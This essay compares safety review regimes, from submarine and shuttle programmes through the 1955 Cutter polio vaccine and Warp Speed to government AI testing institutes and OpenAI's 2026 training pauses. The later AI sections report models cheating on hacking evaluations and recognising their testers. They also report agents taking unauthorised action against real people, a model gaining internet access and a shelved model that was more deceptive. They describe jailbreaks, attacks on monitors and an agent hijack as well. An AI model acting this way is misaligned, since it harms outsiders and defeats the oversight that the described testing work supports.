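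The comparison is a little unfair to NASA. The shuttle was an experimental machine, and some of its dangerous parts could not be redesigned or replaced. The Navy could also let a submarine sail at a shallow depth while it waited for its certificate, but NASA had no similar option because a shuttle either launched or stayed on the ground. Neither difficulty, however, explains why NASA let waivers go unreviewed for a decade.

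### Can this be built before a disaster?

Before SUBSAFE, the Navy had already built a nuclear safety programme, beginning with its first nuclear-powered ship, the submarine *Nautilus*, which went to sea in 1955. By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for a combined total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. Naval Reactors, the organisation in charge of them, made the engineers who owned the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate group of inspectors. These engineers had to report problems quickly and listen to people who disagreed. SUBSAFE borrowed some of this approach.

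Only *Thresher*'s reactor, not its seawater pipes, had therefore gone through a strict safety programme, perhaps partly because radiation frightened people from the start, while submariners had lived with the danger of flooding for decades. Naval Reactors also had an unusually powerful leader in Hyman Rickover, who held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so its success may be hard to repeat.

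The Columbia investigators also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which was founded in 1960, when the United States was racing to build missiles and rockets. It checks Air Force rockets from the design stage onwards and sends the Air Force a formal letter when it has verified that one is ready to launch. The investigators reported that 2.9% of the rockets launched with its help failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. But those figures come from a briefing linked to the corporation, and the two groups may have included different rockets, some much newer than others.

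The disasters of 1963 and 1967 mainly made delay acceptable, though they also taught engineers some new things. The Navy had ultrasound before *Thresher* sank, and NASA knew that materials burned fiercely in oxygen, but neither was willing to delay work because of what it knew until people had died. That willingness can also fade, as it did in the Navy by the mid-1980s. NASA gradually undid many of the reforms it made after *Challenger*, and the same problems had returned by *Columbia*'s last mission.

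A disaster does not guarantee strong safety review, even at first. The Navy had described its response to *Thresher* to a congressional committee at hearings in 1963 and 1964, so Congress had a model when it acted on the Apollo 1 fire, but it gave NASA an advisory panel instead.

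## Vaccine review in 1955 and 2020

The United States reformed its vaccine regulation after a disaster in 1955. In April a small government laboratory licensed the first polio vaccine on the day the trial results came out, and within two weeks some of that vaccine was paralysing children. The government enlarged the laboratory in June. Its successor, now part of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewed the covid-19 vaccines in 2020 during another crash programme.

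### A vaccine before the summer

Polio epidemics came in summer and affected young children most, killing some and leaving others unable to walk or breathe unaided. Jonas Salk, a virologist at the University of Pittsburgh, made a vaccine from poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. In 1954 a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, tested it in a trial with well over a million children.

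The results were due in spring 1955, and everyone involved wanted vaccine ready for that summer. In August 1954, before anybody knew whether the vaccine worked, the Foundation ordered up to 27 million doses of 1 cubic centimetre (cc) each from five manufacturers. The Laboratory of Biologics Control, which oversaw vaccines for the US Public Health Service, also began early. It inspected the factories and started reading manufacturers' records in January 1955, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955).

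On 12 April the trial's evaluator announced that the vaccine worked. The same day a panel of consultants unanimously recommended licensing it, the government licensed six companies, and the laboratory began releasing batches.

Starting early was sensible, but the Laboratory of Biologics Control did too little checking before release. For the 1954 trial, by contrast, every batch had to pass safety tests at the manufacturer, in Salk's laboratory and at the Laboratory of Biologics Control. This repeated testing was justified, because two of the first six batches failed the government's tests and two more failed the manufacturers' own. The organisers postponed the trial by four weeks.

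In 1955, however, the laboratory released most batches after reading the manufacturer's paperwork. It had tested about half of them for live virus in cell cultures and completed monkey tests on only six. The children in the trial therefore had more protection than the millions vaccinated after them. The trial had also used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, so its good results did not show that Cutter Laboratories in California could make the vaccine safely.

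### Why the tests missed live virus

Manufacturers grew poliovirus in monkey kidney cells, filtered it, and kept it warm with formaldehyde for at least six days. Too little treatment left live virus in the vaccine, and too much stopped the vaccine from producing immunity. Meier notes in *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever* that this balance was harder to strike than it first appeared.

Technicians tracked the process by diluting samples until they no longer infected cells. For the first two or three days, the amount of live virus fell by a steady proportion each day. After that there was too little to measure easily, so Salk assumed that it kept falling at the same rate. In *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, Cornfield, Halperin and Moore work through an example in which the virus falls a millionfold in two and a half days. If that rate holds,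 by day six there is one infectious dose in every 125 million cc. Salk wrote that a long enough treatment "guarantees absolute safety".

But if scraps of tissue shield a tiny fraction of the virus from the formaldehyde, the line looks straight for two and a half days and then flattens out. In one version of the example, every 50 cc still contains an infectious dose no matter how long the treatment lasts.

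Cornfield and colleagues, who were government statisticians, checked one manufacturer's records. Of 104 components made for the vaccine, 12 still contained live virus when the treatment should have killed all of it. The early graphs for those 12 looked no different from those for the components that passed.

Safety therefore depended on testing the finished product, and small samples can easily miss rare contamination. Suppose one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, and an inspector tests 100 doses chosen at random. The chance that all 100 are clean is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Testing 1,000 doses would still miss the contamination 37% of the time. The inspector would need to test about 3,000 doses to cut that to 5%. If the batch went to 100,000 children, about 100 of them would get live virus.

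Incomplete records made this worse. Manufacturers sent in records only for the batches they wanted to release, not for the ones they had thrown away. If every batch a company makes contains the same small amount of live virus, some will fail the test and others will pass by luck, but the ones that pass are just as dangerous. The failed batches are then the only warning, and the laboratory had not asked for their records.

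### Bernice Eddy's monkeys

Bernice Eddy, who tested polio vaccine at the laboratory, may have found the problem beforehand. According to later accounts, some monkeys became paralysed after she injected them with Cutter's vaccine. She told the laboratory's chief, William Workman. He did not pass the finding to the panel that advised on licensing, and he moved her off polio work.

The official report of June 1955 does not mention this. It lists six production batches that the laboratory had fully tested in monkeys and cell cultures, all with negative results. Eddy may have been testing other batches, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile. The National Library of Medicine's catalogue entry for an interview with her, *Eddy, Bernice, Dec. 4, 1986*, lists "holding back her polio vaccine research" as a topic. That might refer to her later discovery of a monkey virus in polio vaccine.

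If the accounts are right, the laboratory had measured the hazard in time, but the result went no further than one man who was under great pressure to have vaccine ready. A rule requiring every failed test to be reported to the outside advisers would have required almost no extra resources.

### The recall and the suspension

On 25 April the Public Health Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralysed about a week after vaccination. The next day it received reports of five more cases from California. All six children had received Cutter's vaccine. On 27 April the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to recall it, and the company notified its distributors in less than an hour.

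The day after that, the Communicable Disease Center, now the CDC, created a polio surveillance unit. It consisted of two epidemiologists and a secretary, according to the CDC's *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*. State health departments reported every case to it, and it issued daily bulletins that the *New York Times* put on its front page.

The link between Cutter's vaccine and polio was unusually easy to recognise because little polio was circulating in April 1955 and, in 43 of 55 cases with full records, paralysis began in the injected limb. By late May, investigators had counted 35 cases among children who received Cutter's vaccine at school clinics, compared with the five that past rates would have predicted.

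At first, advisers thought the other companies' vaccine could stay in use. A week later another group of advisers questioned the manufacturers and at last saw data on the discarded batches. On 7 May Scheele recommended suspending all polio vaccinations until scientists had inspected each factory. They cleared Parke Davis's vaccine on 13 May and most of the rest over the following weeks.

Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *A Summary of Data on Cases of Poliomyelitis*, counted these cases by October:

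| | Polio cases | Paralysed | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who received Cutter's vaccine | 79 | 61 | 5 |
| Their families | 105 | 80 | 4 |
| Other people in their communities | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| Total | 204 | 158 | 11 |

More than half of the victims had never received the vaccine. They caught the virus from someone who had, or from someone that person had infected. About 405,000 people received Cutter's vaccine, but two of its production batches accounted for 138 of the 168 cases that investigators could trace to a batch.

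Later totals vary. The CDC gives 260 cases, including milder ones. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* and DocsTeach's *Press Release Statement by the President about the Polio Vaccine Situation* both give 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead. The FDA's *Ruth L. Kirschstein* puts the number paralysed at nearly 200. These sources probably used different cut-off dates and definitions of paralysis.

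On any of these counts, the vaccine was a disaster. Cornfield and colleagues calculated that it led to about 40 cases of paralysis per 100,000 people vaccinated. In 1954, natural polio paralysed about 50 per 100,000 children aged five to nine in the trial areas.

Time's *Cutter Verdict* reports that the official inquiry concluded that Cutter had not killed all the virus and that "fundamental weaknesses" in the government's tests had let the surviving virus through. Scheele said there was no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's 2006 review of the physician Paul Offit's book on the case, adds that the manufacturers did not completely understand the process they were using.

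### A larger laboratory in eight weeks

By the end of May the Public Health Service had rewritten its requirements. Manufacturers had to test for live virus at two critical points, including after filling the vials, and the government began to turn its advisory standards into binding regulations. A new technical committee also reviewed how consistently each factory produced safe batches before recommending any for release.

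The tests used much larger samples. If a batch contained five live virus particles per litre, a single test of 500 cc would miss them about 8% of the time, and the full series of tests would miss them less than once in 100,000 times. These figures are correct only if the test always detects a single particle, which Cornfield and colleagues doubted. But the test was sensitive enough to have caught the worst lots. When laboratories retested 16 of the 17 lots of Cutter's vaccine, they found live virus in all six of the lots that epidemiologists had linked to excess polio.

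On 9 June the laboratory became the Division of Biologics Standards, a separate part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with a larger staff. Until then it had been one unit of a research institute that focused mainly on other work. By early July it had assigned six scientists to work with the six manufacturers in their factories.

Manufacturers released 37.5 million cc of vaccine between the change in the rules and the end of 1955, and nobody linked any of it to a case of polio. Production methods improved at the same time, so this result cannot be attributed to the new tests alone.

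The government could do this in eight weeks because a 1902 law already gave it control over vaccines, the companies needed its licences, and its staff knew the factories. The division moved to the FDA in 1972 and eventually became the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research, which was in charge of reviewing vaccines when covid-19 arrived.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the health and defence departments. It aimed to have covid vaccines ready by January 2021, although new vaccines usually took many years to develop.

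Companies normally finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, because most products fail along the way. Warp Speed overlapped the stages. Manufacturers built production lines and made millions of doses during the trials, and would have thrown the doses away if a vaccine failed. The government paid for much of this. It funded most of Moderna's development and agreed in August to pay up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own trial, but it had a government order worth $1.95 billion if its vaccine succeeded.

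The Foundation had taken the same kind of financial risk in 1954. Overlapping the stages puts money at risk, but it doesn't endanger patients unless someone also shortens the safety checks. In 2020 the final trials were at least as large as ordinary vaccine trials. Moderna's had about 30,000 participants, and Pfizer's and Johnson & Johnson's had about 44,000 each. Roughly half of the participants received a placebo.

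Each trial also had a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who, unlike the companies, could see during the trial which participants had received the vaccine. NIH organised a shared board for the government-funded trials, and Pfizer had a separate one. The boards reviewed the results at intervals and could recommend a pause.

AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson both paused their vaccine trials in 2020 while rivals continued theirs. AstraZeneca stopped its trials in September after a British participant developed a serious neurological illness, and the FDA kept the American trial on hold for more than six weeks. Johnson & Johnson paused for 11 days in October after a young man had a blood clot in the brain.

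### Two months of follow-up

President Trump repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. The FDA was poorly placed to resist this pressure, because the president appoints its commissioner and its reputation had suffered. In August the commissioner, Stephen Hahn, had apologised for exaggerating the benefits of treating covid patients with blood plasma.

That September, FDA staff drafted rules for authorising a vaccine in an emergency. They wanted at least half the participants in a trial to have been followed for two months or more after their last dose. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The large trials had started in late July and used two doses several weeks apart, so the rule made authorisation before the election practically impossible.

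The White House held up the draft for about two weeks, and Trump said it sounded like "a political move". But the FDA had already told the companies what it expected, and on 6 October it published the requirement in briefing papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. The White House cleared the formal guidance later that day, and Trump called the rules a "political hit job".

Publication played much the same role here as in the dispute over the Fermi reactor, except that this time the reviewers published their own standard before the decision. The companies also had reasons to side with the FDA. A vaccine that people distrusted would be hard to sell, and nine companies had promised in September not to seek approval before they had good evidence. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, had said he would resign if the government approved a vaccine before it was ready.

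Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020. FDA scientists reanalysed the trial data themselves, and the outside advisers met in public on 10 December and voted 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. The *Washington Post* reported that the White House chief of staff had told Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, to authorise it that day or resign. Hahn disputed this account. Because the advisers had already voted, any pressure is unlikely to have affected more than the hour of the authorisation.

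### Too slow, or too fast?

The economist Alex Tabarrok and others thought the FDA was too slow. Covid was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day while the agency reviewed Pfizer's application, and Britain had authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA did. Doses were scarce at first, so authorising the vaccine nine days earlier would have prevented far fewer deaths than occurred in those nine days. But the first doses went to care homes and hospitals, where they mattered most. The criticism seems fair, since the FDA could probably have held its advisers' meeting sooner without losing much scrutiny.

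Others worried about haste, and more than 60 scientists and ethicists wrote to Pfizer in September, asking it to wait until at least late November before applying. Peter Doshi, an editor at the *BMJ*, correctly pointed out that the trials mostly counted mild illness and could not establish whether the vaccines prevented deaths or stopped people from spreading the virus. Later data showed strong protection against severe disease, but protection against infection faded within months. Many more people would have died that winter if regulators had waited for trials large enough to measure deaths.

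### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

Even a trial with 44,000 people cannot detect very rare harms, the same sampling problem as in 1955. The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021. On 13 April, it and the CDC recommended a pause because six vaccinated women had developed blood clots in the brain together with low platelet counts, a rare and dangerous combination, and one had died. By then Americans had received about 6.8 million doses.

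The pause lasted ten days and also gave the agencies time to warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. By the end, they had confirmed 15 cases and three deaths after about 8 million doses. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in the trial. At a rate of 15 cases per 8 million doses, a trial of that size had a 96% chance of including no cases.

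Later tests suggested, though, that the trial probably had included one case, that of the young man whose clot stopped it in October. Investigators at the time found no clear link to the vaccine. One case was too few to interpret until doctors in Europe noticed similar clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used a related technology.

Some critics said the pause would frighten people away from vaccination over a tiny risk. The FDA and CDC lifted the pause and added a warning, but cases continued to occur. In May 2022, after 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take a different one.

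Monitoring took longer to detect myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Cases were usually mild and occurred mostly in young men after the second dose. By June 2021 the CDC had counted about 41 cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, a far higher rate than that of clots among Johnson & Johnson recipients. The FDA did not add a warning until late June, six months after vaccination began. Young people had been among the last to get the vaccine, but Israel had noticed the problem earlier in the spring.

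### What a new regulator would have lacked

In 1955 officials acted after six cases of polio among roughly 400,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine. In 2021 they acted after six cases of a rare blood clot among 6.8 million people who had received Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, a rate about 17 times lower. They could detect the problem at that rate because the national system for reporting vaccine side effects had been running since 1990 and they knew roughly how often such clots occurred in unvaccinated people. Even if it hires statisticians, a new institution cannot quickly acquire the years of ordinary data needed for this comparison.

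It would also have less influence over companies than the FDA did. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson needed the FDA's approval for dozens of other products and would need it for decades, so defying the agency over one vaccine, even with the White House's support, would not have been worth the risk. The FDA had also told companies in June 2020, before any of them had results, that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective. It could do so quickly because its staff had been setting such standards for years.

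The Laboratory of Biologics Control was also an established regulator with trained staff in 1955, but its experience did not prevent the release of unsafe vaccine. It was small, relied on records that the companies selected, and faced a new kind of product. The surveillance unit that traced the outbreak, by contrast, was new and did very well, although it depended on state health departments that had been recording polio cases for decades.

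The comparison also makes 2020 look somewhat better than it should. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines contained no virus, so their manufacturers had none to kill. But contamination was still possible. In March 2021, Johnson & Johnson found that a contractor's factory in Baltimore had ruined up to 15 million doses' worth of its vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's. FDA inspectors had reported problems at the factory a year earlier, but Warp Speed kept relying on it. None of the contaminated vaccine reached the public, because the FDA had not yet authorised the factory to supply it.

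## Government AI testing institutes, 2023 to 2026

Most of the government bodies that now test advanced AI models have neither the decades of experience nor the binding laws that the FDA had when it reviewed the covid vaccines. Britain set up the first of these bodies, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI began work quickly. By February 2024, it had taken on 23 researchers in about four months and started testing models before their release. Its technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 staff by early 2026.

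The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department after a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The Trump administration re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The centre is part of NIST, the government's measurement institute. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

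### How a test works

Anyone can try a model that is already on sale, but only the developer can give testers access before release. AISI said in 2024 that it concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones.

The testers then look for dangerous abilities. To find out the most that a model can do, they remove some of its restrictions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. A filter left on might hide an ability that a criminal could use by bypassing it.

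The two main kinds of hacking test differ in scale. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it must carry out a whole multi-step attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers several other security risks. AISI has also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals gives less protection.

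Testing safeguards is a separate job in which the filters stay on and testers try to get past them with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that makes it answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Another AISI team attacks the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models.

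Finally, the institute reports to the developer, to other parts of government and sometimes to the public.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also tested Mythos Preview in a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

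Three successes in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, but a single success was enough to show that the model could complete the simulation. The simulation was easier than many real targets because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

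The evaluation had no visible effect on the release. Before AISI published its report, Anthropic had decided to hold the model back from the public and give it to a limited group of organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. AISI may have shared early findings with Anthropic before that decision. In June, Anthropic released a public version with more safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

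Within weeks of the Mythos report, AISI found that a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also carry out one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, so the precaution by then covered only part of the problem.

AISI published its report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September 2026. In simulations, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI had published its own safety documentation, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 25 days before AISI's report. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* credits the company's own investigation with finding that Astra's hacking ability was "critical", the level that required extra safeguards before deployment.

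### What the tests can miss

AISI has openly acknowledged that these abilities are hard to measure. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut may look more capable than it is, or its ability to find the shortcut may itself be worrying.

Test results also depend on how much computing power the testers let a model use. When AISI raised the limit, models solved harder tasks, and the estimated pace of progress across the field changed. An institute that can't afford long tests may therefore underestimate the danger.

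Models may also notice that someone is testing them. AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified AISI and one of the human operators. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual or deliberately do badly. OpenAI acknowledged a related limit in its documents on Astra, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Similarly, steel plates for the Liberty ships passed every required test and still cracked in the cold.

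The tests themselves have caused harm. In the summer of 2026, during a routine hacking evaluation, AI agents at AISI took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 19 such actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could reach outsiders because they had open internet access, which made the tests realistic. The two fatal accidents at Los Alamos also happened during tests of a hazard.

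AISI published an account of the incident and tightened the security of its tests. In October it reported on these changes and the remaining work.

On 12 October AISI also published guidance for developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It sets out the practices AISI thinks companies most urgently need and how AISI will work with those companies. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models. The guidance is advisory, and AISI has no power to enforce it.

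### Money and people

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with an acting director |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Publication | Regular | Largely halted since June 2026 |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives CAISSI's budget allocation and says it is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The United States spends far less than Britain on its testing institute, even though it has most of the leading AI companies.

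CAISI can draw on somewhat more than the $10 million. It leads a taskforce with experts from the Defense and Energy departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other parts of government. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

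Jake Taylor, who says he established the American centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI is improving rapidly while governments' capacity to check it is not. AISI's growth shows that a government can build capacity if it pays for it. But AISI also found that the length of the hacking tasks models could do alone was doubling every few months, and no institute can double its staff that often.

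Hiring is also awkward because the people best able to test an AI model are often those whom AI companies want to build one, and many have already worked for the companies. The Manhattan Project could recruit radiologists for its health divisions because it didn't need them to design the bomb. AISI advertises its senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a strength. In Washington, however, the administration pushed out CAISI's director Collin Burns in April 2026 after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. A rule against hiring from the industry would make reviewers look more independent, but it would also exclude much of the available talent.

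### Empty posts at the Pentagon

The US Defense Department's Responsible AI programme is meant to make the department's own AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office running the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

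The auditors also looked at the programme's working council, the department's permanent forum for coordinating this work since 2021. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Even after meetings resumed, the council had no charter setting out who was responsible for what.

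This comes close to the symbolic review that Meyer and Rowan described, with a title and an organisation chart but hardly anyone to do the work. The gap also had practical effects. Officials in four parts of the department told the auditors they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, struggled to find out what others were doing while it set up its own AI governance. The department accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

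Meanwhile, the administration was asking for more testing, which needs people to carry it out. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes a memorandum requiring "rigorous security and functionality measures" for AI across the national security agencies.

### The halt to public reports

CAISSI used to publish some of its findings. In September 2025, under its previous name, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models were already public, so the report could warn users but not affect the release.

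The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites a 9 June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report by Amrith Ramkumar that the White House was reining in the centre. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told it to pause its public reports while they put a new executive order into effect. The centre could still test models and share its results inside the government.

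President Trump had signed the order on 2 June. It invited companies to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days. The order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified testing process, which some officials thought duplicated CAISI's existing work. The cybersecurity agency was also short of people, having lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

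Officials had some reason to keep findings secret. They worried that people could use AI models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report might show attackers which model to use. Rivals can also learn from published findings how close they are to each other, which in some of the race models leads them to cut corners on safety.

However, besides withholding results from the public, the order let the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with AI developers and researchers. A developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. At Camp Detrick, the safety division's results at least reached the people running the laboratories.

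Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 30 June asking it to let the centre resume publishing its research as far as possible. He argued that published findings helped other researchers and drew attention to security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The Associated Press reported in November that the American centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. At least one result has come out since the centre stopped. In July AISI published a joint assessment with the centre on a British website. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at hacking, a finding that suited the White House.

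The rules for the new testing are also hard to examine. The administration refused to give key documents about its voluntary framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September agreement between the two, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Reporting to the White House

After Burns left, Chris Fall ran the centre for a few months and then resigned. It has not had a permanent director since, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

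The White House has become more involved in running CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

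Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that being closer to the president could make CAISSI more prominent and bring it more money. This reply has some merit. The wartime board on cracked ships was effective partly because its members helped run the shipbuilding programme and could order the repairs themselves.

So far, though, the events of 2026 support the critics. If the reported dates are right, Cairncross and Kratsios were already helping to manage the centre when Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing. In November its budget was still $10 million. No one has shown that the White House altered a finding, but the reports are secret, so outsiders could not tell if it had.

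The administration has also asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact signed in September, but it has not explained how it will monitor them. CAISSI's findings are therefore one of the few possible checks on what the companies report about themselves.

### Who can stop a release

If a company refuses to provide a model for testing, or releases it despite a bad result, AISI and CAISI can only object.

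SAN reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, on national security grounds, to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest models. *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, by Sy and Hudgins, called the intervention unprecedented. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but there is no public sign that its testers were involved in the order.

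The order also showed that Washington could cut off AISI's access to most of the models it tests, because they come from American companies. AISI tested Mythos 5 that summer, so the ban either didn't apply to it or didn't last.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and test the models itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the company to withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

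The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers, so the office has had little time to use them. Companies do not need its approval to release a model, unlike vaccine makers, who need the FDA's. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and they had many duties besides testing models.

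Recalling an open-weight model would not work well, because anyone can download it and keep a copy. In July 2026 AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A regulator that held back a leading closed model might therefore gain only a few months before people could download a model with similar hacking ability.

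### Fixes without a veto

The institutes have persuaded companies to fix security flaws. In 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

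Testers from the two institutes found a universal jailbreak that got past the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic said it restructured those safeguards as a result, instead of just blocking the one attack. AISI reported that its work on biological risks with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks.

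These accounts come from the companies and the institutes, which all benefit from looking cooperative. But they describe specific flaws and repairs, which is better evidence than a general statement that testing was useful. They also resemble the early successes that the Reactor Safeguard Committee achieved in private.

That committee's private advice had less influence once more money was at stake. Fixing a filter costs an AI company much less than cancelling a launch, and in both 2025 cases the company kept its product on the market while making the repairs.

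## Company safety reviews, outside evaluators and auditors in AI

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release. No government testing institute had the power to require these steps.

### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in AI training, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company was already under pressure over a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but it said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack. It had also rated Astra, then unreleased, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Under its internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, that rating committed OpenAI to pausing development while it worked out better protections.

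Most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical, so OpenAI had made this promise well in advance and then kept it even though that meant stopping some work. But OpenAI also did the rating itself, chose which work to stop and decided when to restart it. It was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, it published its safety documentation for Astra.

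A longer interruption followed from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access. It also said that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone at OpenAI still has to give that order.

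In late September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

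So safety findings changed OpenAI's decisions, and the company accepted delays during a race. The delays were short, though, and OpenAI didn't need any outsider's agreement to restart work. It is also unclear whether Jain's team could have held the model back against management's wishes, which stop authority would require.

### Safety cases

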